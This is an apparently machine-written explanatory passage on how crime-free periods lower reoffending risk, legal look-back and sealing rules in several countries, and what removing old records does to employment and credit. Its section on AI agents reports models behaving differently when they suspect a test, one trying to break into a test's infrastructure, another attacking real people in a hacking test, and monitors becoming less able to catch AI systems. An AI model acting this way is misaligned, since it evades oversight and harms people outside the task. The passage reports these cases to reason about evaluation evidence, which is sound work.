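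The effect of age can be modest within any ten-year period. *Examining Benchmarks of Sexual Recidivism Rates*, an analysis of Canadian and American studies, cites estimates that the risk of sexual reoffending falls by 2 to 3 percent a year. If that decline compounds, the risk falls by 18 to 26 percent over ten years, much less than it fell through sorting in the invented group.

Some evidence favors a mixture of sorting and change in individual risk. *Assessing Risk-Based Policies for Pretrial Release and Split Sentencing*, a study of jail policy in Los Angeles, fitted five models to the reoffending of 110,313 parolees. The best one assumed that some people never reoffend, which is pure sorting, but it also let the risk for the others rise briefly after release and then decline. The data consisted of only nine figures, one per year over three years for each of three risk categories, which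 is too few to separate the two processes with much confidence.

A group's risk can fall over a clean period because people change or because high-risk people reoffend early and drop out of the group. The cause makes no difference to a single forecast, because an applicant whose group has a 2.4 percent hazard after ten clean years has that risk either way. It does affect what a waiting period is for. If people change, the wait may produce a safer employee, but if high-risk people are only dropping out, the wait just gives the employer information, and better information could replace it. RAND's *Having Trouble Finding Good Workers?* (2026), a guide for employers, recommends looking at completed training programs as well as time, age and earlier convictions, and calls completion "a signal that a person has changed". Completion could equally be a signal that the person was low-risk all along,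 since high-risk people may be less likely to finish, but the employer can use it in either case.

### When most violations go unnoticed

If the authorities detect only one in five violations in the invented group, instead of all of them, a high-risk person has a 6 percent chance each year of a recorded violation, and a low-risk person has a 0.4 percent chance. Their chances of a clean year on record are 0.94 and 0.996, a ratio of 0.944. Ten years without a recorded violation multiply the starting odds of 0.429 by 0.944 ten times, which gives 0.240. The chance that the person is high-risk is then 19 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when every violation is detected.

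The real risk of a violation in the next year is then 7.4 percent, but the recorded risk is only 1.5 percent because the records miss four out of five violations. The person would need about 58 clean years to bring the chance of being high-risk down to 1.5 percent.

A rough formula covers both cases. Multiply the number of periods by the share of violations that someone would have detected, and call the result the exposure, *E*. If *H* and *L* are the hazards of high-risk and low-risk people, then

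odds after the clean period ≈ odds before × e^(−*E*(*H* − *L*)).

The approximation is good when a detected violation in any one period is unlikely. A clean period is evidence only in proportion to its exposure. Ten clean years in which one violation in five would be detected give an exposure of 2, so they are about as strong evidence as two clean years under full observation. If exposure is zero, the odds don't change, however long the clean period.

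People whose records look the same can differ in how likely they are to be caught reoffending. The National Academies give the example of two people who commit the same crime, one of them in an area with more police. The police may arrest that person again while the other's crime goes undetected. A clean year in the heavily policed area is therefore better evidence of low risk than a clean year elsewhere. A clean year on parole, with drug tests and required reports to an officer, is also stronger evidence than a clean year without supervision.

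Detection matters most for sexual offenses, because many victims never report them. Scurich and John built a statistical model to estimate how much sexual reoffending is missing from the records, assuming that each offender's risk stays constant. According to *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure*, Hanson, an expert witness in a court case, objected that risk falls with time and that the model had no category for people who never reoffend. The paper accepts that risk might fall but rejects the second objection, arguing that any living person has some chance of offending.

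Hanson's objection that risk falls with time is harder to prove than it looks. Even if each person's risk stays constant, a group's recorded hazard can fall because the riskiest people tend to be caught first, leaving a lower-risk group. This sorting is slow when detection is poor. In the invented group with one violation in five detected, the recorded hazard falls only from 2.1 to 1.5 percent in ten years. A steep fall in recorded sexual offenses would therefore suggest real change in the offenders, unless many of them had died, moved away or gone back to prison.

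### Starting the forecast on the day of the check

Courts and parole boards need to know the risk on the day they sentence or release someone, and most forecasting tools estimate that risk. The reset principle in *Providing Another Chance* instead requires an estimate of the risk on the day of the background check.

To make such estimates, Bushway and colleagues borrowed survival functions from medicine, where they give the share of patients still alive after a certain time. Here *S*(*t*) is the share of people with no new conviction after *t* years. Someone who has been clean for *s* years has a chance of *S*(*s* + *t*) / *S*(*s*) of staying clean for another *t* years. In the invented group with full detection, *S*(10) is 58 percent and *S*(20) is 47 percent, so the chance of a violation within the next ten years is 42 percent on the day of conviction and 19 percent after ten clean years.

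Official figures on released prisoners follow the same pattern. Of the people released in 34 states in 2012, the National Academies' table shows that 36.8 percent had a new arrest within one year, 61.5 percent within three and 70.8 percent within five. In the fourth and fifth years, police arrested another 9.3 percent of the original group, which is 24 percent of the 38.5 percent who had gone three years without an arrest. The yearly risk of arrest among people not yet rearrested was therefore 37 percent in the first year, about 22 percent in each of the next two, and about 13 percent in each of the last two.

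Much larger differences come from who is in the sample, and these can be mistaken for effects of the reset principle. *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (Antenangeli and Durose, 2021) reports that 82 percent of the people released had a new arrest within ten years. RAND reports that about 75 percent of people with a first conviction in North Carolina had no second conviction within ten years. Both figures are measured from the old event, so resetting explains none of the gap. The first counts arrests among people leaving prison, while the second counts convictions among everyone with a first conviction, including those who never went to prison.

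Kalra, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Sampling Methods Paint Vastly Different Pictures of Recidivism*, argue that the most-cited recidivism rates come from samples that overrepresent people who return repeatedly. Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2019), in *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program*, corrected for this by giving people less weight the more times they left prison during the study, so someone with three releases counts a third as much as someone with one. In records from 16 states, 43 percent of the people released in 2000 had not returned to prison by 2014. The estimated share is 65 percent among everyone who was in prison at some time in those years.

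Rhodes and colleagues don't regard the lower figure as a mistake. A state planning for the people it will release next year needs the rate for a whole release cohort, including people who return often. Neither figure suits an employer as it stands, because most applicants have been free for some time. An employer needs a rate based on a sample of people rather than releases, with the forecast starting on the day of the check.

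Forecasts of this sort need a lot of data. Bushway and colleagues ask for at least ten years of conviction records on people who are not currently in prison, and for the model to be tested on people whose records were not used to build it. They prefer convictions to arrests, which avoids counting people arrested by mistake but misses more crimes. Within five years, 71 percent of the people released in 2012 had a new arrest but only 54 percent had a new conviction, and some of those arrested but not convicted had probably committed the crime they were arrested for.

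The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* notes that such records require long-term surveillance, which raises privacy questions. It also quotes the RAND researchers' warning that a model that works in one context may fail in another. North Carolina's convictions are therefore a weak guide to convictions in other states.

### Clean periods of AI agents

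Time alone does not change how an AI agent behaves. Unless someone alters its model, instructions or memory, a clean period can only help to show what kind of agent it already was. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances to misbehave were observed rather than how many days passed.

Suppose that 30 percent of a company's agents open a forbidden file once in every 1,000 chances, and the rest once in every 100,000. An agent that its owner switched off for a month has had no chances to open the file, so the probability that it is in the first group is still 30 percent. After 1,000 observed chances without a violation, the probability is 14 percent. After 5,000, which a busy agent could reach in a day, it is 0.3 percent.

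Under the scoring rule that cut the payments agent to 0.56, 79 normal actions restore its permission to send money. In this example, those 79 clean actions would lower the probability that the agent is bad only from 30 percent to 28. If bad agents misbehaved once in every ten chances, the same 79 actions would make it very unlikely that the agent is bad. A clean run is much better evidence against frequent misbehavior than against rare misbehavior. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* clean trials one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent misbehaves less than once in a million actions therefore takes about three million clean ones.

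A clean period also has to include situations like the one that led to the misbehavior. If the payments agent tried to open the payroll file because an attacker had hidden a command in an invoice, handling thousands of ordinary invoices properly doesn't show what it would do with the next hidden command. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Tests that the model could solve honestly would have given it less reason to do this.

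A clean period also proves less if some violations go undetected. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating and estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. An administrator can do the same with an agent's logs. If the monitor catches four out of five violations, 5,000 actions with no detected violations count as only 4,000. UK AISI still treats its figures as a lower bound on cheating.

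A model being tested may suspect that it is being watched, a problem that criminal records mostly lack. If a bad model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it is as likely as a good model to behave well in a test it suspects, so good behavior there doesn't change the odds that the model is bad. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavior tests. In 43 percent of them, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

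cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed behavior, or in which direction. If it always made the model behave better, 1,000 clean tests would count as about 570. They could count for much less if the model is most suspicious in the scenarios that offer the greatest temptation, which may also look the most contrived. Monitoring can't be relied on to make up the difference, since UK AISI, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes from its tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

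Bad conduct can be important evidence even when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried during a UK AISI hacking test to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake at work.

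## Legal limits on how far back a decision may look

Legislatures and courts have already fixed how long many old violations may count. Blumstein and Nakamura knew of no evidence for the seven-year period that an American agency chose for port workers. Laws on credit reports, record sealing and, in England, long prison sentences also use seven years. The effect of each rule also depends on when the count starts. Seven years from an arrest can end long before seven years from release, and under some laws a new conviction restarts the count.

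### Credit files and background checks in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits what American credit bureaus and background-check companies may put in a report. Under the current law, a bankruptcy may appear for ten years after the court's order, a limit Congress cut from fourteen years in 1978. An arrest or a civil judgment may appear for seven years after the date of entry, or until the deadline for suing passes, if that is later. A tax lien, which is a claim on a taxpayer's property, may appear until seven years after the taxpayer pays.

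Lenders often sell unpaid debts to collection companies, and each sale could look like a new event that restarts the seven years. To prevent this, since 1996 the period has started 180 days after the missed payment that led to the collection. If a borrower stopped paying a credit card on January 1, 2020, the entry has to disappear at the end of June 2027, even if the lender sold the debt in 2024. Later conduct doesn't change that date. If the borrower defaults on a second card, that default gets a separate entry with its own seven years.

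Until 1998, a company had to leave arrests, indictments and convictions out of its reports once more than seven years had passed since the disposition, release or parole. Congress then deleted that rule and kept a limit only for arrests. The warehouse applicant's conviction can therefore still be reported, but if prosecutors had dropped her case, the arrest would now be too old to report.

None of these limits applies to a report for a job that pays $75,000 a year or more, or for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more. Congress last raised these amounts in 1996, from $20,000 for jobs and $50,000 for loans and insurance. Prices have roughly doubled since, so the exception now covers many ordinary jobs. A care worker earning $35,000 can do a great deal of harm, though the exception seems to be based on the idea that a bad hire does more harm in a better-paid job.

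One legal limit excludes recent information rather than old. The national credit bureaus must leave out a veteran's medical debt during its first year if they know it is one. A recent bill may be unpaid only because an insurer or a government office is slow, so the newest entries are the least informative.

Other laws restrict the employer instead of the reporting company. Granik and Kulow, in *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026), count 37 states and more than 150 cities and counties with some version of a "fair chance" law. Many only delay questions about criminal records until later in the hiring process, but some forbid employers to reject an applicant over an old or irrelevant conviction. A background report may therefore legally include a conviction that the employer cannot use to reject the applicant.

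### Criminal sentencing

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines, federal judges count back from the day the defendant began the new crime. An earlier prison sentence of more than thirteen months adds three points to the defendant's criminal history score if a court imposed it within the previous fifteen years, or if the defendant was in prison for it at any time in those years. A twenty-year sentence that ended fourteen years before the new crime therefore counts, even though the court imposed it 34 years before. Shorter sentences add one or two points if a court imposed them within the previous ten years. For most crimes committed before the age of eighteen, the window is five years. Some sentences never count, including those for hitchhiking, loitering and public drunkenness, and those from foreign or tribal courts.

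The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), in force since November 1, include the table that converts criminal history points into months in prison. For a crime at level 20, on a scale of 43, a defendant with no points faces 33 to 41 months. One old three-point sentence raises the range to 37 to 46 months, unless it falls even a day outside the fifteen-year limit. That one-day difference can matter far more to someone with a violent or drug record, because the much harsher "career offender" rule counts only earlier convictions that still earn points.

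A new conviction does not extend the window, but a return to prison for breaking the conditions of release can, even if the violation was not a crime. Suppose a judge gave a man ten months in prison fourteen years before his new crime. That sentence alone is too old to count. If he then went back for six months for breaking his release conditions, the guidelines add the two terms together. The sixteen-month total counts as a long sentence, which has a fifteen-year window that runs from his last release. If that release was thirteen years before the new crime, he gets three points instead of none.

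The Commission has left these windows unchanged for now. Its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2025-2026 Priorities* included a plan to examine how parts of the criminal history chapter work, but none of the seven amendments that followed is about criminal history. The *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) includes a plan to evaluate forty years of guidelines and does not mention the windows.

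States with their own sentencing guidelines differ more in how they measure the period after which old convictions stop counting than in its length. According to *Criminal History Score Wash-Out Periods* (2022), a paper by Washington State's Sentencing Guidelines Commission, the most common period is ten years, and most states start the period at release or at the end of supervision. Washington stops counting its least serious class of felonies after five years without a new conviction and its middle class after ten. It never stops counting the most serious class or felony sex offenses.

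Michigan has an unusual chain rule. A conviction counts if fewer than ten years passed between the person's release and the new crime. Any earlier conviction within ten years of one that counts also counts, and so on back through the record. If a man with convictions in 1999, 2008 and 2017, and short sentences for each, offends again in 2026, all three count. Without the 2017 conviction, the 1999 and 2008 convictions would not count.

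### Records that American states seal automatically

Unlike the sentencing rules, Clean Slate laws require the state to find and seal old records without waiting for the person to apply. *States of Clean Slate End of Year Wrap Up* (2025), from the Clean Slate Initiative, a group that campaigns for these laws, counts thirteen states and Washington, D.C., with these laws and estimates that more than 18 million people will have at least part of their record sealed.

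New York's automatic sealing law took effect in November 2024. The New York State Senate's *Automatic sealing of convictions* sets a waiting period of three years for a misdemeanor and eight for a felony, counted from release, or from sentencing if the person did not go to prison. A new conviction before the sealing date restarts the waiting period for the old one, so both run from the same day. A pending charge, probation or parole delays sealing but does not restart the waiting period. The state then checks at least once every quarter whether the obstacle has gone. Sex offenses and the most serious felonies, except drug felonies, are not sealed.

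Sealing in New York hides a conviction from most employers and landlords, but police, prosecutors and criminal courts can still see it. So can gun-licensing officers, police forces that are hiring, ride-hailing companies, and employers whose staff look after children or elderly people. A sealed conviction can also still increase the penalty for a new crime. Someone suing an employer for negligent hiring may not use a sealed conviction as evidence unless the state had given the employer the record in response to a proper request. Without that protection, a cautious employer would have a reason to search for old convictions elsewhere.

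New York has until November 16, 2027, to finish sealing old cases, and Bay News 9's *Extra funds not expected in N.Y. budget to implement Clean Slate* (2025) reports that 5 million records are eligible. The New York Courts explain that they have to collect each person's convictions from every court in the state and match them with time in jail, on probation and on parole. Starting the clock at release makes sense as a measure of risk, but it is harder to administer because another agency holds the release date. New York also can't yet check automatically for felonies in other states, and such a felony blocks sealing only if federal authorities provide the data.

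Pennsylvania, which passed the first of these laws, uses more categories. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Clean Slate Pennsylvania* lists waiting periods of 30 days for cases that ended without a conviction, five years for the most minor offenses, seven for eligible misdemeanors and ten for drug felonies with a sentence under 30 months. The seven- and ten-year periods must be free of any new misdemeanor or felony conviction. The group says that nearly 1.7 million people have benefited. In the Davis Vanguard's *Clean Slate Initiative Drives National Push for Automated Record Sealing*, it also gives a figure of 56 million sealed records. That is about 33 records per person, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people the law has helped.

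Michigan automatically clears misdemeanors after seven years and felonies after ten. For minor misdemeanors, the Michigan Legislature's *Setting aside certain convictions without application* counts the waiting period from sentencing, a date the court already has. BridgeDetroit reports that the state will clear up to four misdemeanors and two felonies per person, but not murder or sexual assault. It had cleared nearly 1.6 million convictions by April 2026, three years after automatic clearing began. Safe and Just Michigan's *Clean Slate Turns Five* (2026) reports that nearly a million people have had part of their record cleared and more than 300,000 have nothing left on theirs.

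The same group points out that Michigan's law does not cover arrests and charges that never led to a conviction. The state can therefore clear a convicted person's entry but leave in place the entry of someone a jury acquitted.

A waiting period in a statute also has little effect until the software to apply it works. Delaware passed its law in 2021, but WHYY's *‘It’s reprehensible’* (2026) reported that the state police still had not automated the process. The first automated batch has since cleared more than 64,000 cases, according to CoastTV, over three times as many as the state processed in all of 2025.

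### Spent convictions in England and Wales

Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a conviction becomes "spent" after a set time. After that, the person can usually deny it, and an employer cannot lawfully reject or dismiss them over it. Shorter periods took effect in October 2023. A fine is now spent one year after conviction. A prison sentence is spent one year after it ends if it was for up to a year, four years after if it was for one to four years, and seven years after if it was longer. Before the change, a sentence of more than four years was never spent. The periods are about half as long for people under eighteen at conviction.

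The waiting period for a prison sentence starts when the whole sentence ends, including the part served under supervision in the community. If the person is convicted again during that period, of anything but the most minor class of offense, neither conviction is spent until both waiting periods have ended. Convictions that led to a life sentence, or to more than four years for a serious violent, sexual or terrorist offense, are never spent.

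Some jobs fall outside the Act, such as teaching, nursing and much care work. For these, the government's Disclosure and Barring Service issues fuller certificates, with separate "filtering" rules on what to leave out. An adult conviction is left out after eleven years if it did not lead to a prison sentence, even a suspended one, and is not on a list of serious offenses. An adult caution, which is a formal police warning, is left out after six years. Until 2020, anyone with more than one conviction had all of them disclosed permanently, however old or minor. The UK Supreme Court found in 2019 that this breached the right to a private life, and ministers dropped the rule.

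If an English court had fined the warehouse applicant for her theft, the conviction would have been spent six years ago and the warehouse could not use it. A care home would still see it for another four years. If she had gone to prison for a month, the warehouse would be in almost the same position, but the care home would see the conviction for the rest of her life.

### Credit files in Germany, and the European Union's rules on scores

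When a court released someone from their remaining debts after insolvency, Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, used to keep a record of it for three years. The public insolvency register deletes the same information after six months. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a private bureau may not keep these records for longer than the public register does. The release is supposed to let people take part in economic life again, and a record that lenders can still see defeats that purpose. SCHUFA had already cut its period to six months that spring, while the case was pending.

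In April 2025 the appeal court in Cologne extended this reasoning to debts that people had paid off late. The public register of debtors deletes an entry once the creditor has been paid, so the court thought that SCHUFA had to do the same. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed, because SCHUFA had received this information from creditors, not from the register, and a lender can learn something from a late payment even after the debt is gone. The industry's code of conduct, which the court accepted as a starting point, allows SCHUFA to keep the entry for three years after payment, or eighteen months if the debtor paid within 100 days and has no other bad entries. Individual circumstances can still justify earlier deletion.

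On the same day as the insolvency judgment, the Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. Such decisions are lawful only under certain conditions, and the person can ask for a human to review the case. The credit bureau can't avoid these duties by arguing that it only supplies the score and the lender makes the decision.

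The EU's AI Act has a broader rule on scoring but no time limits. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rate people over a period of time on their social behavior or personal traits, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to the behavior. For instance, a council could not use such a system to rank applicants for housing by their old library fines. A violation's age presumably affects whether a penalty is proportionate, because a heavy penalty is harder to justify for a small lapse ten years ago than for one last month. The ban protects only human beings, so it doesn't stop a company from holding last week's refusal against the payments agent indefinitely.

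### China's one-time credit repair

In China, bad credit entries are usually kept for five years from the day the bad conduct ends, so the five years do not begin while a debt remains unpaid. In December 2025 the central bank announced a one-time exception for defaults of up to 10,000 yuan each (about $1,400) that occurred between January 2020 and the end of 2025. If the borrower repaid in full by March 31, 2026, the central bank's credit database would stop showing the default, and the borrower would not have to apply.

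The amnesty required repayment, so people who had fallen behind during the pandemic had a reason to settle old debts immediately. Under the normal rule, paying brings little relief for five years. But lenders lose information about who defaulted, and a borrower who expects a second amnesty has less reason to pay on time. Calling the policy one-time was presumably meant to discourage that expectation, though it only works if people believe it.

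### Legal periods and measured risk

The table lists the legal periods for criminal records next to the findings on redemption. The studies measured crime-free years since an arrest or conviction, but many of the legal periods start at release or later, so the wait since arrest or conviction is often longer than the number in the first column.

| Years | Records that the law stops counting or showing | Findings on risk at about that point |
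|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine, or prison up to one year (England and Wales) | Risk of a new arrest still near its highest |
| 3 | Misdemeanor (New York) | Yearly risk of arrest falls below 10 percent after a property crime (3 to 4 years) |
| 4 | Prison from one to four years (England and Wales) | The same after a drug crime (about 4 years) or a violent crime (4 to 7) |
| 7 | Arrest without conviction (US credit reports); misdemeanor (Pennsylvania, Michigan); most prison sentences over four years (England and Wales) | Small remaining gap between people with one old arrest and people with none |
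| 8 | Felony (New York) | Yearly risk falls below 3 percent after a property crime (8 to 11 years) |
| 10 | Felony (Michigan); drug felony (Pennsylvania); shorter sentences (US federal guidelines) | Young Dutch people with few convictions match people with none |
| 15 | Longer prison sentences (US federal guidelines) | Yearly risk falls below 3 percent after a violent crime (11 to 15 years) |
| No limit | Any conviction (US credit reports); life sentences (England and Wales) | Some Dutch people with long records never match people with none |

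American credit reporting law is the clearest case of a rule that lets old offenses count after the risk has faded. An employer learns almost nothing from an applicant's only conviction if it was for a theft thirty years ago. Sentencing rules can also give past crimes too much weight. The Robina Institute notes that defendants with high criminal history scores tend to be older, so the extra prison time often goes to people past their peak years for crime. Laskorunsky (2025) supported a proposal in Minnesota to stop counting misdemeanors after seven years, arguing that older, minor convictions add little to predictions of reoffending.

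The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, proposes in *New Report States Are Re‑Punishing the Past* to limit how much past convictions can add to a sentence, rather than how old they can be. It wants them to account for no more than a tenth of any sentence of ten years or longer. A cap would reduce the harm from a badly chosen time window, because including or excluding a conviction would change the sentence less. But it would protect a defendant with a conviction from last year as much as one with a conviction from 1995, which is hard to defend if the record counts as evidence of risk.

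The look-back periods in English and New York law are shorter than a strict risk standard would allow. One year after a short prison sentence, the chance of reoffending is still high. Soothill and Francis, as summarized by the Sentencing Guidelines Commission, found that people convicted in their youth come close to the risk level of people the same age with no convictions after about ten years without a new conviction. New York's three-year period for misdemeanors is easier to defend, because it matches the lenient standard for property crime and misdemeanors are less serious than the felonies in Blumstein and Nakamura's samples.

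These shorter periods are meant to get people into work, which may itself lower the risk, and lawmakers limited the danger by keeping the records open to police, courts and employers in sensitive jobs. Under the English filtering rules, a care home can see a conviction for eleven years when a warehouse can see it for only one. That difference fits the evidence better than a single period would, because a bad hire can do more harm in a care home even if the applicant's risk is the same.

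Much of the remaining gap comes from ideas about punishment. In England the waiting period depends on the length of the sentence, which reflects how serious the court thought the crime was. Risk depends more on age and the number of earlier convictions, but hardly any of these laws consider age, apart from special rules for the young. Michigan's chain rule for sentencing comes closer to the evidence, since it counts convictions in a long, unbroken record for decades but drops a single old conviction after ten years.

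The choice of which time to count can also conflict with the evidence. The English rule ignores time served under supervision after release, although a year without reoffending during that period is especially good evidence of low risk. A rule based on risk would count that year, perhaps as more than one year.

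## What happens when old records are removed

Lawmakers who remove old records hope this will help people get better jobs or cheaper loans without putting others at risk. Economists can test this because many laws remove a record on a date set years in advance. Little else in a person's life is likely to change on that date, so a sudden change in pay or borrowing is probably an effect of the removal.

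### Clearing a conviction on request

Before Michigan automated the process, people with a conviction had to wait five years and then ask a judge to set it aside. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) found that only 6.5 percent of those who qualified obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. Within a year of expungement, their wages were more than 22 percent higher than their earlier earnings would have predicted, mainly because some unemployed people found jobs and others moved into steadier work. Police arrested about 7 percent of them again within five years.

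Neither figure isolates the effect of expungement. People who apply to a court may be about to look for work, and might have earned more anyway. Selbin, McCrary and Epstein (2018) also found higher earnings after people in California cleared their records, but those people tended to apply after a period of unusually low earnings, and earnings often recover from such a drop on their own.

### Records that drop out by law

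Laws that remove records without an application avoid this problem, because nobody chooses the removal date. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax data. Those data include wages reported by employers, even for people who file no tax return.

Researchers first measured the loss of employment that removing records might reverse. After a first felony conviction, the share of people with any wages fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the place, and was still lower six years later. Even a first misdemeanor charge that ended without a conviction was followed by a drop of about 6 points that lasted as long. Addiction or illness could explain part of this, but employers do react to records. In a survey of hiring professionals, half said they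 would not hire a well-qualified candidate charged a year earlier with misdemeanor drug possession, even without a conviction.

The researchers then examined three removals:

- **Dropped charges after seven years.** Federal law keeps these out of background reports for most jobs. The researchers confirmed this with one company's checks for 288 employers, which included no dropped charge more than seven years old. They followed people who had no convictions, whose reports therefore went blank. The share with wages did not rise above its earlier trend.
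- **Convictions after seven years in Maryland.** State law stops employers from requesting older convictions for jobs that pay under $20,000 a year, and a major background-check company leaves them out for all Maryland jobs unless the employer asks otherwise. Employment there did not diverge from employment in the three states without such a rule.
- **Automatic sealing in Pennsylvania.** The state sealed millions of dropped charges between June 2019 and June 2020 but at first passed over people who owed court fines. The researchers compared young adults in the two groups, none of whom had a conviction. Sealing made no detectable difference to employment, even though some of the charges were only about 18 months old.

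Agan and colleagues cite research that found no employment gain from New Zealand's sealing of convictions after seven years, or from limits on access to older records in Massachusetts. Onal (2022) examined four American states with automatic expungement and found no statistically significant effects. The U.S. Department of Labor rated that study's causal evidence as moderate.

The Clean Slate Initiative, which helped fund the research by Agan and colleagues, objects in *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* that Pennsylvania sealed the records just as the pandemic began, when young workers were losing jobs, and that the study covered only charges without a conviction. Both are fair objections to the Pennsylvania result, but they matter less for New Zealand and for the Maryland comparison, which covers convictions and uses mostly earlier years. No one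 has yet measured what happens if a state seals convictions within a year or two.

### Why clearing a record may come too late

One reason for the small effects is that many employers already discount old records. In the survey by Agan and colleagues, only 15 to 25 percent of hiring professionals would reject a qualified applicant over a dropped drug or theft charge from seven years earlier, so removing the charge at that point can change only their decisions.

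This explanation is incomplete, because employment stays low for years after a charge. The researchers suggest that a record does lasting damage because the person loses a job, has a gap in their work history, and moves into temporary work that doesn't lead to better jobs. Sealing the record does not change that work history. If the warehouse applicant had spent her seven years in short-term jobs, an employer who never heard of the theft might still prefer someone with steadier experience.

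Gig work is a way to test this explanation. Ride-hailing companies run background checks on everyone but hardly look at work history, so a record may be the only thing keeping an applicant out. Seven years after the last charge or conviction, the share of people with gig earnings rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 0.3 percent, which more than doubled it but added only four people in every thousand. The rise was about as large in states where background reports may still show old convictions. Agan and colleagues think some platforms apply their own seven-year rule. If so, the companies' choice mattered more than the law.

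Denver studied another group for whom the record was the last obstacle to a job. They had provisional offers from New York health-care employers, but each had at least one conviction and needed state clearance to work. Officials used a guideline based on redemption research, under which ten years since the last conviction counted in the applicant's favor. The process was formal enough for Denver to treat clearance as close to random among otherwise similar applicants. Those cleared because of the guideline later worked and earned meaningfully more. On average, clearance did not change their chance of a new arrest, though it lowered the chance for men.

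Ignoring an old conviction helped people who already had a job offer, but hiding one usually did little for people without an offer. The groups also differ in other ways, and a health-care applicant with an offer is probably easier to employ than the average person with a record. Still, both findings fit the idea that an old record is one of several barriers to employment.

### Automatic sealing in 2025 and 2026

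Recent research on automatic sealing has mostly examined whether states carry it out. Chien (2025), in *Clean Slate, Dirty Data*, counts around half of American states that must now seal eligible records automatically. The Clean Slate Initiative's summary, *New Research Demonstrates How Automated Sealing Laws are Living up to Their Promise*, describes major progress towards sealing all eligible records. The summary cautions that court files often lack the data needed to decide who is eligible, so Chien may have overestimated how many eligible records remain visible.

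Sealing also can't change the behavior of people who don't know about it. According to Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate*, many people don't know that the state has sealed their records, and some therefore don't apply for jobs or housing. Telling them may not be enough. When California reduced some old felonies to misdemeanors, researchers told a randomly chosen group of people about the change, and that group's employment was no better than that of people who weren't told. *Clean Slate Implementation* (2026) describes a study under way in nine states that includes repeat interviews and two survey rounds of 750 people each.

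Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) credits these laws with better employment outcomes, a more favorable view than the tax data support. Sealing could still help people in ways that wage records don't measure. In *Understanding the Intent and Impact*, Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore (2025) count more than 42,000 state and federal restrictions that can apply to someone with a conviction. A person who gets a lease may value it even if their pay doesn't rise.

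### Low reoffending without higher pay

People with sealed records rarely reoffend, yet sealing seems to do little for their employment. The low reoffending is probably due mostly to who qualifies for sealing rather than to sealing itself, so the two findings don't conflict.

In the invented group of 1,000 people whose individual risks never change, 32 percent commit a new violation within five years of conviction. Among those who don't, 15 percent commit one in the next five years. A state that sealed records after five clean years would therefore see a 15 percent rate among people with sealed records even if sealing had no effect. If the high-risk people never applied for sealing, the rate would be just under 10 percent, close to the 7 percent rearrested in Michigan, although the measures differ.

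Judges may also refuse the applicants who worry them most. The Michigan figures therefore show that the people who obtained expungement were safe, which matters to a landlord, but not that expungement made them safer. They are also weak evidence about the more than nine in ten eligible people who did not obtain expungement. Automatic sealing covers those people too, so the reoffending rate among people whose records are sealed automatically could well be higher.

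Agan and colleagues found that six years after their last case, people in the Texas county were no more likely to commit a crime than a randomly chosen member of the population. This suggests that waiting is enough for many people, though it would take longer for their risk to fall to that of people with no record.

### When a bankruptcy drops off the file

Removing a record has much larger effects on credit, because lenders decide quickly and rely heavily on credit files. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, studied the American rule that removes a bankruptcy from credit files after ten years. The study used files on 44,000 people who had been through Chapter 7, the form of bankruptcy that cancels most debts at once, and a separate set on 100,000 randomly chosen consumers. Musto compared each person's file before the bankruptcy disappeared with the same file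 a year later, then subtracted the change among people whose bankruptcies were still visible.

Among people whose bankruptcy records were removed, those with relatively good scores gained most. Their credit scores rose past those of 19 percent of the general population, and their card limits rose by an average of $1,800. People with worse scores gained less because they had other problems on their files.

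Over the next couple of years, people whose bankruptcy records had been removed had more debt, more late payments and lower scores than other consumers with the same starting scores. Information about the old bankruptcies would evidently still have been useful to lenders. The extra credit may also have made matters worse by letting people borrow more.

Later American studies also find that people get more credit after old records are removed. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* reports higher scores, lower interest rates and more car loans once a bankruptcy leaves the file. In 2017 the credit bureaus deleted other public records, and *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* estimates that card limits rose by 6 percent for people who had a record deleted, and that their card debt rose as much.

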